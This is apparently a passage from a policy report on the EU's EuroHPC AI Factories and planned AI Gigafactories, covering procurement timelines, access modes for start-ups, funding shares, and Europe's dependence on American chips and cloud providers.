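| MeluXina-AI | Dec 2024 | Contract July 2026 |
| LUMI-AI | Dec 2024 | Contract August 2026; users in 2027 |
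| Alice Recoque | Mar 2025 | Due in 2027 |
| Discoverer++ | Mar 2025 | Bids due June 2026 |
| AI:AT | Mar 2025 | First stage of tender closed April 2026 |
| SLAIF | Mar 2025 | In preparation in January 2026 |
| PIAST | Mar 2025 | Board approval of tender posted November 2026 |
| NLAIF | Oct 2025 | First stage of tender closed April 2026 |
| Other five third-round sites | Oct 2025 | No tender stage given in January 2026 |

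JUPITER ranked fifth in the world in November 2026, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). The AI Factory programme contributed little to JUPITER, which EuroHPC had ordered before the programme existed. LISA, an AI-oriented upgrade of Leonardo, appeared in the same ranking for the first time. The Italian factory can use LISA until its own machine arrives.

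EuroHPC JU (2026) announced the first contract, for HammerHAI, in March. The Mimer contract followed in April, and NAISS's *Bull to deliver AI-optimised supercomputer for Mimer AI Factory* (2026) said the system would be installed later in the year. The Italian contract also dates from April, according to EuroHPC JU's July announcement of the MeluXina-AI contract. The LUMI-AI contract followed in August, and Jensen called it the sixth for an AI Factory. Only five are listed here, and the missing one is probably either Alice Recoque or the MareNostrum 5 upgrade.

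Bulgaria's schedule for Discoverer++ looks unrealistic compared with LUMI-AI's. EuroHPC JU's tender notice for Discoverer++ (2026) set a bid deadline of 12 June 2026 and planned to have the machine in place by the end of the year. Mercell's listing of the tender, which puts the contract's value at €54.2 million, gives a deadline two weeks later. LUMI-AI took about 15 months to go from tender launch to contract, and CSC's *Bull selected to deliver LUMI-AI supercomputer, powering next-generation AI workloads and beyond* gives the second half of 2027 as the expected deployment date.

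PIAST, the Poznań site, is further behind. The Board selected it in March 2025, but EuroHPC JU posted the decision approving its tender 20 months later, on 17 November 2026. The Dutch site joined seven months after PIAST but overtook it. EuroHPC JU's tender notice for NLAIF (2026) dates from March 2026, only two weeks after the notice for Austria's AI:AT.

In October 2026 EuroHPC also posted an amendment to the Board's selection of second-round hosts for new machines, a group that includes only Austria, Bulgaria, Poland and Slovenia. EuroHPC does not appear to have explained what changed, which could be anything from a host's legal name to a budget.

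Many factories opened without their new supercomputers. In January 2026 six of them, including those in Finland, Spain and Italy, were offering access to supercomputers they already had. The Finnish factory has done so since April 2025. In October 2025 TechCentral.ie described the first 13 factories as "in operation", which can be true of a factory before EuroHPC has ordered its AI-optimised supercomputer.

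### Many sites or a few large ones

Supporters of a wide network can point to the help that each factory offers small companies in its own country. The sites also have different specialities, such as engineering and manufacturing in Stuttgart and sensitive material like health records at the Dutch factory. In its action plan, the Commission praised the public network for giving developers and researchers "an open environment". The best evidence for this approach is that existing centres could start helping users more than a year before their new machines arrived.

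But good local support does not require a local supercomputer. EuroHPC itself recommends Antennas in its slides to cover the EU "without having to invest in a dedicated supercomputer every time". Austria, Slovenia, Czechia, Poland and Romania already had access to a large AI machine because each had joined another country's factory in the first round, yet each later won at least one factory of its own. Poland now has two, plus a share in LUMI-AI.

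Critics argue that the network spreads the money too thinly, and the budgets support this. Under the original caps, €800 million would have paid the EU's share of four machines at the maximum rate, but EuroHPC chose 15 new machines and an upgrade. The later sites are mostly small. For example, W.Media's *€70 Million Gaia AI Factory to be established in Poland* puts the cost of the whole Kraków project at less than a fifth of the LUMI-AI contract. Sharing a large machine can also be good value for a small country. Sigma2 reports that Norway's share of LUMI-AI provides more computing power and storage than all of Olivia, the country's most powerful supercomputer.

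Size matters most for training large models, which needs many chips working together. EuroHPC expects its largest factories to have about 25,000 advanced AI processors each. The Commission acknowledged that this is enough only for middle-range models in its case for Gigafactories, which the Council of the EU circulated. Smaller machines can still adapt and run models, so the objection is weaker for companies that do not train their own from scratch.

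The Commission has responded by adding large sites and keeping the small ones. EuroHPC's Gigafactory call of July 2026 offers up to €10 billion in EU and national funding and should attract at least €20 billion from private investors, according to ERA Portal Austria (2026). The public funding is nearly four times what the EU and the participating countries had committed to all the AI Factories and Antennas by October 2025.

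## Do the AI Factories serve start-ups and European sovereignty?

A start-up can get free computing time at an AI Factory within days, but there is little public evidence of how many do. The AI Factories partly serve European sovereignty. Their machines are in the EU, and public bodies own and run them, but American companies designed their AI processors. The planned Gigafactories would give Europe much more computing power, but with less public control over it.

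### How EuroHPC and the hosts divide the time

EuroHPC allocates up to half of an AI-optimised supercomputer's time, in line with the EU's share of the cost. The host's side allocates the rest by its own rules. EuroHPC's share is often smaller on older machines. For example, the Czech centre IT4Innovations reserves 35% of its Karolina supercomputer for EuroHPC's calls, according to the centre's *Karolina supercomputer users celebrate success at EuroHPC User Days 2025* (2025).

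One example is MeluXina-AI, the machine on order for Luxembourg, which will have over 2,100 AI accelerators, according to EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories services*. Accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs) or similar chips, and one chip working for one hour provides one "GPU hour". If 2,100 chips ran all year and the EU paid half the cost, the GPU hours would be divided as follows.

| Part of the machine's time | GPU hours a year | Share of the machine |
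|---|---|---|
| Luxembourg's half | 9.2 million | 50% |
| EuroHPC's half | 9.2 million | 50% |
| Ceiling within EuroHPC's half for AI industrial innovation | 2.8 million | 15% |
| Ceiling within EuroHPC's half for paid commercial use | 1.8 million | 10% |

The 2021 founding law limits commercial use to 20% of the Union's share of access time. This cap still applies, because in January 2026 the Council of the EU changed only the general article on who may use the supercomputers. The cap does not affect small firms' own innovation work, for which access is free.

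The ceiling that matters more for start-ups is in EuroHPC's access policy, which reserves up to 30% of EuroHPC's share for AI industrial innovation, the track meant for them. In the Luxembourg example, the full 30% would cover about 55 projects a year at 50,000 GPU hours each.

Since January 2026, governments have been able to give EuroHPC some of their own half as well, mainly for start-ups and small firms. But this does not count towards a country's contribution, so governments have little financial reason to do it.

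### What a start-up can apply for

EuroHPC has three access modes for companies. EuroHPC JU's *Playground Access to AI factories* (2025) describes the simplest, which is for beginners. They can apply at any time and get access on a first-come, first-served basis, without a competition. EuroHPC JU's *Fast Lane Access to AI factories* describes a second mode for firms that already know how to use a supercomputer, and EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Calls* includes a third, called Large Scale. A fourth mode is for science and EU-funded projects.

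| Mode | Who may apply | Computing time | Period | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | Small firms, start-ups and other new users from industry | Small; apparently 5,000 GPU hours in 2025 | 1 to 3 months | 2 working days |
| Fast Lane | Small firms and start-ups with experience | Up to 50,000 GPU hours | 1 to 3 months | 4 working days |
| Large Scale | Companies with large models or applications | More than 50,000 GPU hours | Up to 1 year | Evaluation after each of two monthly cut-offs |
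| AI for science and EU projects | Universities, research institutes, public authorities, companies | 20,000 to 90,000 node hours in 2025 | 12 months | About 1 month of peer review |

The 2025 amounts come from the slides *Access to the EuroHPC JU supercomputers* (2025). A node is one of the computers in a supercomputer, and a node built for AI usually contains several GPUs. The slides gave six months for the science mode, but *High-Performance Computing AI Factories/AI Gigafactories* (Pelegrin, 2026) gives twelve.

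The access modes for companies are fast by the standards of public supercomputing. Pelegrin says reviews for EuroHPC's regular scientific access take four months, or six for the largest projects. Computing time awarded through EuroHPC's calls is free, according to EuroHPC JU's *FAQs AI Factories*. In return, users generally have to acknowledge the machine in their publications, contribute to publicity events and submit a report when their allocation ends. The Factories and Antennas also give start-ups and small firms free support.

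The quick modes, however, provide fairly little computing power. A firm that spreads 50,000 GPU hours over three months can run about 23 GPUs continuously. That is useful for adapting an existing model or testing a product, but far too little to train a large general-purpose model from scratch. A company that wants to do that needs the Large Scale mode and has to pass an evaluation.

EuroHPC recently formalised the body responsible for such reviews. In August 2026 Jensen appointed 91 experts to the Access Resource Committee for two years, according to EuroHPC JU's *The Access Resource Committee Bureau holds inaugural meeting* (2026). The experts check the scientific peer review of access proposals.

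### What is known about the users

Between December 2021 and October 2025, 2,334 projects received time on EuroHPC's machines, according to *The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking* (Wood, 2025). They used 145 million node hours, an average of about 62,000 each. But these figures cover every type of access, including physics and climate research, and most of the period came before the AI Factories.

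No separate count of applications, awards or start-ups served through the AI Factory modes appears to be public for 2025 or 2026. EuroHPC should be able to produce one, since it processes the applications and users have to report at the end. Until it publishes one, outsiders cannot tell whether start-ups use all the computing time available to them.

The Turkish company NewMind AI, for example, developed AI tools for the legal sector and did a key part of the work on Karolina's GPUs after applying through a EuroHPC call. Its researcher Özgür Uğur won a best paper award for the project in 2025, IT4Innovations reports. The policy is meant to serve companies like this, but EuroHPC already had calls open to companies before it created the AI Factories, and IT4Innovations does not say which call NewMind AI used.

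The think tank interface criticised the make-up of the first 13 Factories, finding that research institutions dominated the partnerships behind them. Only two had no research or academic partner. Interface warned that so little industry involvement could hold back adoption by the start-ups and small firms the EU hopes to attract. The concern is reasonable, but a university computing centre can serve companies well, and partner lists don't show who uses the Factories.

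### What is European about the machines

Sovereignty can refer to several things, and the AI Factories do better on some than on others.

All 19 sites are in EU Member States, and EuroHPC owns the new AI-optimised machines for at least their first five years. No foreign company can sell or move them.

The AI Factories' hosts, mostly public computing centres and universities, run the machines and look after users' data, so a start-up there does not depend on an American cloud company. In the commercial market, the EU's five largest cloud providers are all American, according to a European Commission report quoted in *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (McNeil, 2026). The Commission warned that dependence on such companies exposes data to access by foreign governments and could interrupt services.

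Europe depends almost entirely on the United States for chips. Wood counted 30,324 GPUs in EuroHPC's working systems in October 2025, all from Nvidia or AMD. Another 27,104, all from Nvidia, were on the way for machines that included JUPITER and Daedalus. Even JUPITER, Jensen's example of digital sovereignty, runs AI on American processors. Wood's count predates the 2026 contracts. The French company Bull is building LUMI-AI and Mimer, but a European manufacturer can still use imported chips.

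Much AI software relies on CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and developers have to adapt this software before it will run well on other chips. A centre switching to a European processor would therefore have to adapt its software as well as replace its hardware.

EuroHPC has legal tools to change this. It must take supply-chain security into account in its tenders, and its Governing Board may restrict which suppliers can bid. The founding law also allows EuroHPC to be the first buyer of supercomputers that use technology developed mainly in the Union, which would give a new European chip a customer before it had succeeded on the market. The experimental platforms at some AI Factories have a similar purpose.

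But the law does not oblige EuroHPC to buy European. In the 2026 version of EuroHPC's mission, the Council of the EU wanted its infrastructure based "as far as possible on a European supply chain", while also using "the best components". These aims currently conflict for training AI models, because start-ups would get slower machines or wait longer for them if EuroHPC insisted on European processors. EuroHPC has so far put performance first, which is better for users today but does little to reduce dependence on American chips.

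### Why the Commission wanted larger sites

The Commission considers even the largest AI Factories, with about 25,000 processors each, suitable only for middle-range models. MeluXina-AI will have about a twelfth as many processors.

The Council of the EU therefore added AI Gigafactories to EuroHPC's founding law through Regulation 2026/150, in force since 20 January 2026. It expected the next generation of the most advanced models to need sites with at least three to four times as many top processors as the most powerful AI Factories. According to Pelegrin's slides, a Gigafactory would have more than 100,000 processors and 100 to 250 megawatts of power, and would cost €4 billion to €5 billion.

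Even the planned Gigafactories would be small by international standards. In September 2026 the largest AI data centre in operation was Colossus 2 in the United States, with an estimated 946 megawatts for its computing equipment, according to the research group Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. A single Gigafactory would have about a tenth to a quarter of that capacity. All seven planned sites together would have 700 to 1,750 megawatts, roughly as much as one or two sites the size of Colossus 2. The first would open in 2028 at the earliest, when the largest American sites will probably have grown.

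EuroHPC opened the call for up to seven Gigafactories on 30 July 2026. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, called access to computing power on this scale "a strategic necessity for Europe", McNeil reports.

### Who pays for a Gigafactory

The EU may cover up to 17% of the cost of a Gigafactory's computing equipment, and the participating countries must at least match that. The private consortium pays for everything else, including operation. The law lets EuroHPC provide the public money either by helping to buy the equipment and owning part of it, or by promising to buy computing time of the same value.

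EuroHPC chose to buy computing time at the AI Gigafactories, according to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026). The public authorities pay only when the site is working, so taxpayers carry less of the construction risk. A guaranteed customer should also help the consortium to borrow. EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches AI Gigafactories call* (2026) describes the public money as an "anchor customer" that reduces the risk for private investors. The drawback is that EuroHPC will own none of the equipment, whereas at an AI Factory it owns the new supercomputer.

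If the EU and the participating countries each pay 17%, together they get 34% of the computing time, and the consortium can sell the other 66%. The EU's share is free for small firms' innovation projects, public bodies and companies working on EU-funded research. The EU can also use its share for projects, chosen in an EU-wide competition, that develop advanced open models.

The call has two lots, and each site is to be built in two phases. The first lot is for up to four projects, according to Agence Europe. Each can receive up to €100 million from the EU in the first phase and up to €400 million more in the second. The EU pays at most 17% of the value of a site's equipment, so a site would need about €2.9 billion of equipment to receive the full €500 million.

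In the first phase, these four sites need only 25,000 processors each, the same as the largest AI Factory. They become Gigafactories under the 2026 regulation only if they expand. Funding for the expansion is uncertain. Open Future reports that the EU has committed €1 billion from its current budget, while the other €4 billion depends on the budget after 2027, which the EU has not yet adopted. The "€10 billion" in the headlines includes that €4 billion, as well as national money that has to match the EU's.

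### Would the Gigafactories make Europe less dependent?

Open Future, which works on digital policy, doubts that the AI Factories serve start-ups and European sovereignty. Its main objection is that the tender allows "hyperscalers", the very large cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, to be anchor customers of a Gigafactory. They may keep control of the services they offer their own users there, and these services may fall outside the site's "overall conditions of sovereignty". European public money could help build data centres for the companies whose dominance the policy is meant to reduce.

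This could easily happen, because a private operator needs large customers from the start. Open Future cites a Commission impact assessment finding that data-centre operators often lease new capacity to Amazon, Microsoft and Google because such contracts pay back the investment sooner. Open Future also questions whether European companies and researchers will need sites of this size. If they don't, the hyperscalers could remain the main customers for years.

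The industry group EAIF (2026) had raised a related concern in March, before the call opened. It wanted EuroHPC to assess every consortium for "structural dependencies" on non-European cloud and computing companies.

The Commission argues that Europe will rely on American providers anyway if it does not build large sites of its own. The tender partly addresses the objection about customers by requiring any bidder that starts with a few large ones to present a plan, with deadlines, for attracting a broader range of European customers. How effective this is depends on whether EuroHPC enforces the deadlines once the site is open and needs the revenue.

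The Council of the EU put several other safeguards into the regulation:

- The company or body that represents the consortium must have its headquarters in the Union and be under the control of owners established there.
- EuroHPC must restrict or exclude consortium members from non-participating countries if their involvement would harm the Union's security or autonomy.
- Besides changes of ownership, the public funders must approve any move of critical assets out of the Union.
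- Users from outside the Union must meet the same eligibility conditions as consortium members.

These rules protect well against a foreign takeover of a site, but less well against commercial dependence. An American cloud company that meets the eligibility conditions can rent a large part of a Gigafactory without owning any of it, and an operator that earns most of its income from one customer will find it hard to refuse that customer's demands. Open Future's objection is therefore convincing for the early years, when the sites will have few other customers.

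The rules will not change where the chips come from either. Consortia may buy hardware from Europe or from "likeminded countries", according to CDE Almería's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe’s computing capacity*, and may reserve part of their purchases for European start-ups. But Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* reports that the Commission has signed letters of intent with the American companies AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure the hardware. The letters follow up on the EU's trade deal with the United States. They may help Europe get scarce chips, but they also tie its largest AI project more closely to American suppliers.

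### The bids so far

Bids were due on 12 November 2026. In October EuroHPC moved the deadline to 3 December after receiving none, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). No other outlet appears to have confirmed that reason, and it is not unusual for bids of this size to still be outstanding three weeks before a deadline.

The second postponement is more worrying. On 5 November EuroHPC moved the deadline for the first lot to 4 February 2027 to give governments time to commit money, according to *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (Stan, 2026). Some of the national funding was evidently not in place, although the regulation required governments to commit it before the call opened.

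The second lot kept its deadline of 3 December. EuroHPC does not appear to have announced how many bids it received.

Stan reports that Nokia, Telia, Nscale, Verda and Skeleton want to link sites in Oulu (Finland), Iru (Estonia) and Valmiera (Latvia) with a fourth in Sweden. At least one would have to reach the scale of a Gigafactory by itself. According to The Portugal Brief's *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid* (2026), Portugal is planning a bid for Sines, with up to €200 million of public money for computing time and a matching sum from EuroHPC. Sedlák reports in *Sliby vs. realita* that bureaucracy is slowing the project down in Czechia.

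EuroHPC planned to choose the winners in early 2027 and have the sites running within 18 months of signing the contracts. Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train next-generation AI technologies* (2026) gave mid-2028 as the target. That now looks optimistic for the first lot, because its bids are due almost three months later than planned.
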